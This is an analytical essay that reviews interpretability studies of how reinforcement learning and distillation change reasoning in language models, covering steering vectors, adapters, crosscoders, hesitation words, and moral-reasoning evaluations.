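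Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, made the most detailed attempt to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. In a revised version for ICML 2026, they conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. Their results support the claim about reinforcement learning better than the one about distillation.

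### Earlier evidence of reuse

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model has already learned predates today's reasoning models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small networks on artificial tasks, so they knew what each network could do before fine-tuning. One network counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some training sets, the new letter's count always exceeded the old letter's by a fixed number. If that number is 3, the network can count four of the old letter, add 3 and correctly answer 7 without learning to count the new one.

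Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. They could often restore the original ability by removing a few weights or neurons, or by training the model a little more on the old task. A wrapper that adds a constant gives wrong answers when the two counts differ by any other amount, so testing the model on new strings where they do would expose it.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuned versions of a real language model reuse its existing mechanisms. Their task lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and asks what one of them contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic each scored 82%. The researchers found 72 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that could match the full Llama-7B's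 accuracy on this task. When they disabled the other heads in the fine-tuned models, those models still scored 73% and 72%, almost nine tenths of their full accuracy.

That share includes what the model could do before training. Of the 16 points that fine-tuning added, the original heads account for 7 in one model and 6 in the other. When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models directly, they found larger sets of 175 heads that included roughly all of the original ones, so fine-tuning had both strengthened and extended an existing mechanism.

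Reuse may also be easier to find on tasks that the base model already does fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned small models on mathematics that the models had mostly got wrong before. The components involved stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did.

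### Sorting sentences and steering the base model

Venhoff and colleagues first sort a trained model's sentences into kinds of reasoning step. They had the model write traces for 12,102 exam questions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each average from at most three directions out of a short list. Each direction defines a category of sentence. The lists had between 5 and 15 directions. Another language model read examples from each category and named it, typically with labels such as "Arithmetic Computation", "Symbol and Term Definitions" and "Answer Declarations".

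The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five different random seeds, 93% of the categories matched on average. A person also named 15 categories without seeing the model's names, and their names agreed fully with the model's on 8 and partly on 6.

The next step is to find a steering vector for each category. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to bring about a chosen behaviour. The base model reads the trained model's traces and guesses each next token. Wherever its first guess is wrong, the researchers look up the category and adjust that category's vector so that adding it makes the trained model's token more probable. The amount they add at position p is

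α(hₚ, c) · V_c

where V_c is the vector for category c, hₚ is the base model's activations at that position, and α is a strength set by a small extra network. The base model's own weights stay the same.

When the resulting hybrid solves a new problem, the base model writes the solution while the trained model processes the same text. Where the two would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder picks a category from the trained model's activations, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model's activations. On the bulb problem, the base model might be about to write "5 × 8" where the trained model would write "Each box". The vector might then steer the base model towards breaking the problem into parts, but the base model would still have to work out that 8 − 3 = 5.

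### How much of the gap the hybrids recover

The researchers measure success by the gap recovered, the share of the accuracy difference between base and trained model that the hybrid restores:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base)

One of the trained models, ORZ-32B, comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. On MATH500, the base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and ORZ-32B 95.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base model and ORZ-32B, or about 60% of the gap.

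| Trained model | MATH500: base, hybrid, trained | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | |
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3, 36.2, 36.6 | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1, 55.2, 58.6 | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9, 75.7, 87.6 | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8 | 60% | 94% |
| *Distillation from R1* | | | |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5, 68.1, 93.4 | 6% | −3% |
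| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3, 33.1, 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4, 69.5, 97.0 | 18% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5 | 15% | 32% |
| *Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning* | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3 | 14% | 29% |

With a third set of 1,000 competition problems included, average recovery was 76% for the four reinforcement-learning models and about 8% for the four distilled models, or 11% if QwQ-32B is added to the distilled group. The fairest comparison is between the three largest models, which share a base model and have similar final scores. The other comparisons involve differences besides the type of training. For example, the only Llama model is in the distilled group.

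A high recovery percentage can represent a small gain. The 95% recovered for ORZ-0.5B amounts to 8.9 points, while the 60% for ORZ-32B amounts to 20.7. Recovery was also lower for the larger reinforcement-learning models on harder problems. On the two competition sets, the hybrids for the 7B and 32B models failed to recover 40% to 51% of the gap.

### What the controls rule out

Venhoff and colleagues removed or scrambled one part of the method at a time, using ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The figures are averages over GSM8K and MATH500.

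| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered by the two models |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 77% for both |
| Vector from a random category | 20% to 28% |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

The choice of category therefore matters, and the gain doesn't come from disturbing the network arbitrarily. But a vector from the wrong category still recovered about a quarter of the gap, so part of the effect may be a general push towards writing like the trained model. The researchers didn't report these controls for any distilled model.

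One problem in the paper is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model gets it wrong. The hybrid first gives 1, notes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and correctly answers 17. The values of the expression at 0, ½ and 1 limit |a| and |b| to 8 and |c| to 1, so the sum cannot exceed 17, but the hybrid never derives these limits. It may have found the answer by a lucky trial or by recalling a well-known polynomial.

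The base model could probably do better without steering than these scores suggest. The researchers told the base and hybrid models only to answer the question, so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but they told the trained models to reason step by step. In the first version of the paper, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K without steering, compared with about 69.5% in the revised version. The prompt may not be the only difference between the versions. But if the base model can score 92.6% without steering, about 23 of the 26 points that steering added for ORZ-32B only restored what the base model could already do. Testing the unsteered base model with the step-by-step instruction would show how much of the gain requires steering.

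The benchmarks are also all mathematical, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are biased towards numerical work. All the reinforcement-learning pairs use Qwen2.5 models. Some of these were probably pre-trained on MATH-500 questions, so the vectors may have helped the hybrids recall some answers.

### Help from the trained model

The claim that reinforcement learning teaches "when" rests on hybrids that get their timing from the trained model, which reads everything the base model has written, including its mistakes. The researchers argue that the steering is too sparse to give away answers, since it affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. But steering 12% of a 500-token solution involves 60 choices among up to 15 categories. Those choices can carry up to about 234 bits, and specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits.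 The base model has no obvious way to decode an answer from the choices, but sparsity alone doesn't rule that out.

A little help can also raise accuracy substantially without revealing the answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, used the base model Qwen2.5-32B to generate solutions but took the next token from a trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. On AIME 2024, replacing 3.9% of tokens (about 38 per solution) raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. With a stronger trained model, replacing 7.8% raised it to 44%. Where the predictions differed, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three.

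The paper concludes that reinforcement learning steers the base model towards solutions it could already reach. But the trained model chose the decisive tokens, and choosing well among three plausible steps can be the hardest part of solving a problem.

Deciding when to check is also part of reasoning. A hybrid model that checks its work when the trained model would may be relying on the trained model's ability to detect errors, and checking is useless without that ability. If reinforcement learning taught the trained model to detect errors, it improved the model's reasoning, even if the base model could already check its work.

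Vectors that work without a trained model avoid this problem. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on steering vectors alone, with the rest of the network frozen, could match fully trained models on standard mathematics benchmarks. The vectors are the same for every problem, so any adjustment to a particular problem has to come from the base network. This is stronger evidence of elicitation than the hybrids provide, and it supports the view in the pass@k dispute that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The paper notes that other tasks may need more capacity than vectors have.

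### Why recovery is low after distillation

Low recovery is weak evidence that distillation teaches new steps, because poor vectors would produce it too. In the 2025 version of the paper, Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors differently than in the 2026 version and added a general vector for habits such as writing in the first person. The 2025 hybrid for R1-Distill-8B scored 63.4% on GSM8K and recovered 56% of the gap. The 2026 hybrid for the same two models scored 44.0%, slightly below the base model.

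For R1-Distill-32B, recovery on GSM8K fell from 82% in the 2025 version to 32% in the 2026 version. The 2026 hybrid scored 78.4%, below the 92.6% that the base model reached without steering in 2025. If the vectors don't bring out everything the base model can already do, the gap that remains after steering can't all count as new ability. The researchers accept that their way of training the vectors may explain some of the shortfall.

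*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors to make image generators imitate versions trained by reinforcement learning. These vectors recovered most of the gain from that training. Vectors trained directly on the reward produced a larger gain than reinforcement learning had, so the first vectors fell short because of how they were fitted.

The style of R1's traces may have made the vectors worse. The vectors are trained to reproduce the trained model's tokens wherever the base model predicts different ones, and after distillation many of those differences are in phrasing. In the hybrid for R1-Distill-14B, 82% of the steered positions on MATH500 belonged to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", so almost none of the steering was towards calculating, planning or checking. *Sparse but Critical* also found that supervised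 fine-tuning changed the model's predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

### Very small adapters

Researchers can also limit how much training is able to change. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a product of two small matrices:

W′ = W + AB

In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single column and B is a single row. The adapter measures how strongly its input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of a second direction to the output.

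Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 LoRA adapters throughout Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from R1. They compared the result with fine-tuning the whole network on the same traces.

| Test | Before | Rank-1 adapters | Whole network | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
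| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation has to change a model's reasoning steps extensively. But the starting model had already been trained as an assistant, and 1,000 traces may teach less than the full distillation behind the R1-Distill models. Also, although the adapters are small compared with the network, at just under 0.03% of its 32 billion parameters, they contain almost 10 million numbers, about one for each token in the training text, which is enough to encode a new procedure.

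The adapters responded to mathematical symbols and to words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". To see much effect from steering the model with individual adapter directions, the researchers had to use more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then became very prone to writing "Wait" and other words that signal a change of approach. *Tina* (2025), which trained small adapters by reinforcement learning, suggests that they mainly learn the format of reasoning. The rank-1 results don't settle this, because the scores rose but the researchers didn't count format errors separately.

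*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further by training only 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. The paper also reports that the same model scored 88.2% before this training in another setting, so much of the 15-point gain may come from adapting to the prompt or answer format.

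Morris and colleagues explain the contrast by what each method has to store. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, about whether it succeeded. An example response contains far more information, only part of which is relevant to success. Distillation could therefore need a larger change than reinforcement learning simply because it also has to store the teacher's style.

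### New attention heads and an old direction

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast in attention heads. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning activated many new heads, and most of the ones they tracked during supervised fine-tuning stayed active. During reinforcement learning, many of the heads that became active later became inactive, and a few stayed active.

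The researchers found these heads by comparing typical openings from the two models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". These differ mainly in register, so the heads may help produce the style. Disabling some of them lowered a distilled 1.5B model's scores on all four tests but raised a 7B model's scores on three.

Distillation can also give an existing direction a new effect. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B read traces written by its distilled version. They averaged the base model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted its overall average activation. Adding the resulting vector to the distilled model made it backtrack more often, but adding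 it to the base model did not.

The same calculation on the distilled model's activations gave a similar vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither vector worked in the base model. The base model's vector also didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so its effect depended on later processing in the distilled network. Training apparently connected an existing signal to a new response, which goes beyond learning when to use an old step but doesn't amount to building a step from nothing.

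The experiment covered one pair of models, and the direction was often active without backtracking. The researchers measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". The result therefore shows how distillation changed a writing habit, but not whether the habit made the answers more accurate.

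## Separating hesitation words from accuracy inside a distilled model

A distilled model usually writes "wait" more often than its base model and gets more answers right, but the word may have little to do with the improvement. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models still used the word less than once in 20,000 tokens, and phrases such as "hmm" or "let me check" did not take its place. By contrast, after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 models whose base model lacked the word began using it.

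A model can improve without writing "wait", but a distilled model might still depend on the word because it learned both the word and the mathematics from the same traces. To test this, researchers first have to find what training changed inside the network. They can then remove the habit of writing "wait" there and measure accuracy again.

### Two ways to compare a model before and after training

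Each layer of a typical language model consists mainly of attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately.

A crosscoder is a small extra network that learns one list of features for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token and switches on a few features. Each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the trained model, and the active features' directions should add up to each model's activations. To see whether a feature belongs to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

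share = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

A share of ½ means the feature contributes equally to both models, while a share near 1 suggests it is specific to the trained model.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model only the difference between the two networks' feed-forward layers. They keep the base model's feed-forward layer, freeze it, and run a small adapter beside it:

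output = h + F_base(h) + T(h)

T(h) = D · ReLU(E·h + b) + c

Here h stands for the activations after attention, F_base is the base model's feed-forward layer and T is the adapter. The matrix E measures how strongly h matches each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, which switches those features off. The matrix D turns the active features into a change in the output, and b and c are constants. All other parts of the network, including attention, come from the trained model. The researchers train only the adapters, so that the rebuilt network reproduces the trained model's activations and predictions with as few active features as possible.

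Every adapter feature therefore describes part of what training changed in the feed-forward layers. With a crosscoder, researchers have to work out afterwards which features reflect a change.

### How well the rebuilt model matches

The main experiments compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its distilled version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On text written by the distilled model, the two models' most likely next tokens differed 39.2% of the time. With adapters, the figure was between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active. Retraining the feed-forward layers in full, without adapters, brought it to 8.5%.

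Hu and colleagues also built a hybrid that combined the distilled model's attention with the base model's feed-forward layers, without adapters. Averaged over four benchmarks, this hybrid scored 29.4% and wrote 1,237 tokens per response, while the adapter version used in the experiments below scored 55.2% and wrote 7,216 tokens. The changes to attention alone therefore don't produce the higher score or the longer responses, but they may still be necessary for both, because the adapter version uses them too.

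The adapters did not fully match the distilled model's accuracy. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, since the adapters were trained on 50,000 traces from QwQ-32B, while the distilled model was trained on 800,000 samples from R1. On a second pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, the traces came from the trained model itself, and the adapters nearly matched its accuracy.

### What the adapter features respond to

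A language model sorted the 7B adapter's features by the text that activated them and the tokens they made more likely. About 48% looked like general language features, such as those responding to punctuation and common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 9% seemed tied to behaviour distinctive of reasoning models, such as writing "Wait" or revisiting an assumption.

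The researchers then added each group to a minimal version of the adapter, and separately removed each group from the full one.

| Feature group | Effect of adding it: accuracy, length | Effect of removing it: accuracy, length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | +3.1 points, +2,729 tokens | −2.9 points, −4,422 tokens |
| Technical content | +1.3 points, +283 tokens | −1.7 points, −1,186 tokens |
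| General language | +2.0 points, +898 tokens | −2.7 points, −2,240 tokens |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the language and technical features disproportionately affect accuracy, which is true relative to their effect on length. In absolute terms, the reasoning group had the largest effect on accuracy both times, although it was the smallest group. The differences in accuracy are only a point or two, too small to rank the groups reliably, but they give no reason to dismiss the reasoning group as style.

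The labels also describe when a feature is active, not what it contributes to the solution. In the bulb problem, a feature that responds to "8 bulbs" might make the model more likely to subtract the 3 rotten ones before it multiplies. That feature would be labeled technical content, even though it changes the inference.

The minimal version contained only 811 "template" features, which respond to fixed formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. These features alone raised average accuracy from the hybrid's 29.4% to 46.5%, closing two thirds of the gap to the full adapter's score, while responses stayed short. Much of that gain probably came from restoring coherent writing. The hybrid fell into repetitive text in about 32% of its responses, and according to the paper, the adapter needs the template features for coherent output.

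### What leads the model to write "Wait"

One problem from AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly concludes that the bases are 21 and 49, which sum to 70, but its most likely next word is "Wait".

Hu and colleagues traced which parts of the network contributed to that prediction. The largest contributions came from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words. Those features depended on template features and on the base model's processing of the text, but on very few other adapter features.

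If the model had written "Wait" because it doubted the answer, we might expect the trace to lead back to the 70, or to features that detect errors or uncertainty. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the 70 and no adapter features that checked it. Traces from the middle of a solution and from a prompt with a typo looked similar. Distillation seems to have trained the model to write hesitation words at certain points in a text, whether or not it has found a mistake.

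But the trace follows only the adapter features, and the links between them run through the base model's layers. If those layers already check answers, the trace wouldn't show the checking as a separate step. The trace also doesn't explain attention, which distillation changed too. Even if the model writes "Wait" by reflex and not from doubt, the word can be useful, because the model may check its work properly afterward.

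Researchers can measure from the outside whether hesitation follows errors. Kou and colleagues give a model two copies of a partly finished solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and count how often it writes a word such as "wait" within two sentences. They then calculate

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate after correct steps)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A pure reflex gives a d′ of zero. If a model hesitates after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, d′ is 1.1. If the rates rise to 90% and 40%, d′ is 1.5, although false alarms have doubled. These figures are invented, but Kou and colleagues found this kind of change in OLMo-3. Reinforcement learning made its hesitation more sensitive to errors and also more frequent when there was no error. In that model, at least, hesitation carries some information about mistakes.

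### Removing the hesitation features

To test the circuit, Hu and colleagues removed the template features and all 4,812 features that strongly promoted "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", together about 2.5% of the adapter's 229,000 features. This cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and more than halved response length. On AMC 2023, for example, the average fell from 7,200 tokens to 3,200.

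Adding both groups to the hybrid restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the length. The template features alone produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens and the hesitation features alone produced 1.5, so the full rate depends on combining the two groups. Changing 50,000 randomly chosen features had a smaller effect than changing these 5,623.

Accuracy did not fall on MATH500, AMC 2023 or GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), but it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. The model therefore did not need the hesitation words, or the thousands of tokens that came with them, on most of these problems.

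The drop on AIME 2025 deserves more weight than a result on one benchmark out of four usually would. Tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model had probably seen many MATH-500 and AMC questions in pre-training, but not those from AIME 2025. Accuracy may have held on the first two partly because the model remembered some answers and didn't need to check them. AIME is also harder, so the model has more mistakes to catch. The model attempted each of the 30 problems ten times, so the drop is about 18 correct answers out of 300, and some of it could be chance.

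The adapter model only approximates the distilled model, so the researchers also suppressed the same features in the distilled model itself. They added a reversed copy of those features at half strength, because full strength made the output incoherent. Responses again became shorter, but accuracy fell further than it had in the adapter model. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the cruder method, though the distilled model may also rely on hesitation more than its approximation does. They did not repeat the hesitation experiments on the 32B pair, so the evidence comes from one small distilled model.

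### Crosscoder studies that measured words

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) used crosscoders to compare three R1-distilled Qwen models with their base models. Most features were shared, but some of those more specific to the distilled models seemed to represent self-reflection or checking a calculation.

Baek and Tegmark then switched off the features that were active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But" and that belonged more to the distilled model. This made the distilled model much less likely to write those words, while the base model hardly changed. They conclude that the features cause particular types of reasoning. But they measured only the scores the model gave to the words, which would also fall if the features controlled only vocabulary.

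Their steering examples fit that simpler account. Before steering, the distilled model worked out 5 − 1, confirmed the result and answered 4. With one feature's direction added to its activations, it counted on its fingers, imagined coins and apples, at one point answered 1, and then went back to 4. Steering made the model hesitate more without improving its arithmetic. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) likewise steered crosscoder features in a distilled Llama model to see how its reasoning behaviour changed.

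### Features that carry over to other subjects

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tested whether features affect correct answers. They trained two versions of each of two base models, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had used. In their crosscoder analysis, supervised fine-tuning introduced many features specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning introduced few.

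They then looked for the source of the gains that reinforcement learning had produced outside mathematics. From five sets of questions on science, medicine and common sense, they picked those that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They kept the features that were more active on all five sets in the trained model at the end of the text. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

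Switching these features off made the trained models fail between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer between 12.5% and 56% correctly. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and that reinforcement learning strengthened a small set of features that use it.

The choice of questions weakens this argument. The trained models had answered all of theirs correctly and the base models had answered all of theirs wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the trained models' scores and raise the base models' scores. On a four-option question, switching at random from a wrong answer gives the right one a third of the time. Shi and colleagues also tested PIQA, which was not used to choose the features and offers only two options. Changing a wrong answer there always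 makes it correct, so the gains of 28% and 33% show only how often the intervention changed the answer. They report neither a comparison with random features nor the effect on whole benchmarks.

Answer format may also explain part of the result. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, so it did no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 50.5%. If the base model knew many of the answers but didn't give them in the expected format, the features could control how the model answers rather than how it reasons.

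### When a shared feature looks new

The count of new features is also uncertain. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two errors that make a shared feature seem specific to the trained model. Both arise when the crosscoder's training penalises the size of the features, as it did in the work of Baek and Tegmark and of Shi and colleagues.

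In complete shrinkage, the base model uses a feature more weakly than the trained model does, and the crosscoder's penalty shrinks the feature's base direction to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in the trained model and a different combination of features in the base model. When Minder and colleagues compared a small Gemma model before and after chat training, most of the 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model failed a test for these errors. A different method, BatchTopK, largely avoided these errors by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalising their size.

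In the study by Shi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning may therefore have changed the strength of many existing features, and the crosscoder may have counted some of them as new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even BatchTopK crosscoders cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that the model now uses in different contexts.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) points out that small, localised changes contribute little to reconstructing the two models' activations, so the crosscoder uses its few active features for what the models share. This could partly explain why few new features appeared after reinforcement learning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some features for each model. In artificial tests, this found more of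 the true differences but usually more false ones too.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (*Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) used a BatchTopK crosscoder to study on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and a teacher model scores every token. They found no new features after this training or after the supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's traces that often precedes it. They suggest that Shi and colleagues found many because they trained on text from a separate, stronger model, but the two studies also used different kinds of crosscoder.

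This study also includes the control the previous one lacked. The researchers took the changes in feature activity from the preliminary fine-tuning and added them to a student that had skipped it. Accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, but fell to 15.9% when they assigned the same changes to the wrong features. It clearly mattered which features changed, though the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 6.0 points. Some of the largest changes involved conversation layout and the instruction about answer format, so better formatting could account for part of the gain.

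### When a "reasoning feature" responds to wording

Researchers often identify reasoning features by comparing their activity on reasoning traces with their activity on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that this tends to pick out features that respond to words typical of those traces. Traces differ from web text in vocabulary as well as in logic, and methods that allow only a few active features tend to capture the vocabulary.

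A simplified version of their mathematics shows why. Suppose the activations for a reasoning step have two parts of equal total strength. One is a cue such as "wait", which always lies along a single direction with size 1. The other is the step's content, spread over 100 directions with a typical size of 0.1 in each. A penalty on size subtracts, say, 0.2 from the size in every direction and sets any size below that to zero. The cue shrinks to 0.8, keeping 64% of its squared strength. The content disappears in most directions and keeps, on average, only about 1% of its squared strength.

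Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary text in each of 22 set-ups, covering several models, layers and datasets. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words or short phrases that activate it most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. This alone activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the set-up.

The researchers used another language model to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, that model wrote text without reasoning that was meant to activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning in wording meant not to. In the bulb problem, a feature that responds to "let's break this down" might stay inactive when the reasoning is written only as "8 − 3 = 5, and five boxes give 25". None of the 248 features met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature, which had to activate on reasoning in any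 wording and activate little on anything else.

That standard is strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that thorough might also find them for features that represent much simpler concepts. The researchers also tested one feature at a time and acknowledge that a network could spread its reasoning over many features. Their results therefore cast doubt on the label "reasoning feature" but don't show that the models fail to reason.

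The same doubt applies to Hu and colleagues' feature groups, because a language model assigned features to them partly by the text that activated each one. This doubt matters less for the removal experiment, which needed only features that promote hesitation words or respond to the prompt's formatting, and measured answer accuracy directly.

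## Moral and philosophical writing, where there is no answer key

Hu and colleagues could tell what a model lost without the word "wait" because their test questions had known answers. A moral dilemma or a question about free will usually has no agreed answer, so readers tend to judge a response by how well argued it seems. Such impressions can be unreliable, as when crowd workers mistook models that imitated ChatGPT for its equals. Researchers can still change the relevant facts and test whether a model's conclusions change too.

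### A language model of Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers from the model to each question without picking the best ones. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

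Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the model's 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%, while 98 ordinary participants were close to the 20% expected by chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. An expert who recognised Dennett's answer to 39% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 51%.

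These experts knew both Dennett's views and his prose, so they should have easily rejected an answer that plainly contradicted his views. The model's answers therefore probably resembled Dennett's in content as well as style. But the model could have recalled that content, because it had trained on Dennett's decades of writing about free will and the beliefs of robots. The researchers' check for overlapping text is evidence against wholesale copying, but a model can restate a position in new words without reasoning through it.

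The readers also compared the fine-tuned model only with Dennett, not with the original GPT-3. GPT-3 had probably already seen a lot of writing by and about Dennett, so the experiment can't show how much the fine-tuning added.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that their experiment was not a Turing test, because the readers could not question the model. They also decline to attribute Dennett's philosophical opinions to the model.

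### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that alignment training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

Their measure comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who sorted people's moral reasoning into six stages. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife, and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in their choice. Someone at stage 4 might say that Heinz should obey the law because society depends on it, while someone at stage 6 might say that a life matters more than property.

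Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, and a case about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. They used three kinds of prompt and collected more than 600 responses, which another language model assigned to stages.

| Stage | Main kind of reason | People (approximate) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 5% | 0% |
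| 2 | Self-interest | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Law and social order | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Rights and social agreements | 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal principles | 5% | 31% |

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the dilemma about stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages, a mismatch the researchers call moral decoupling.

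The results are good evidence that these models write in the register of stages 5 and 6, but much weaker evidence that they have learned only the register. A model that reasoned from principles would also give principled reasons in every dilemma. Departing from the human average isn't a sign of mimicry either, since a model that simply copied typical people would give mostly stage 4 reasons. Kasat and colleagues expected real reasoning to progress through the stages as models grew, but small and large models are separate systems, not one system at different points in its development.

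The models' choices also varied between dilemmas more than the stage scores suggest. A chart in the paper's appendix shows that the models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, nearly always followed it in the doctor dilemma, and were divided on the other two. According to the caption, the choice depends on the dilemma rather than the model. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's comparison of the models to a system that gives identical outputs for different inputs.

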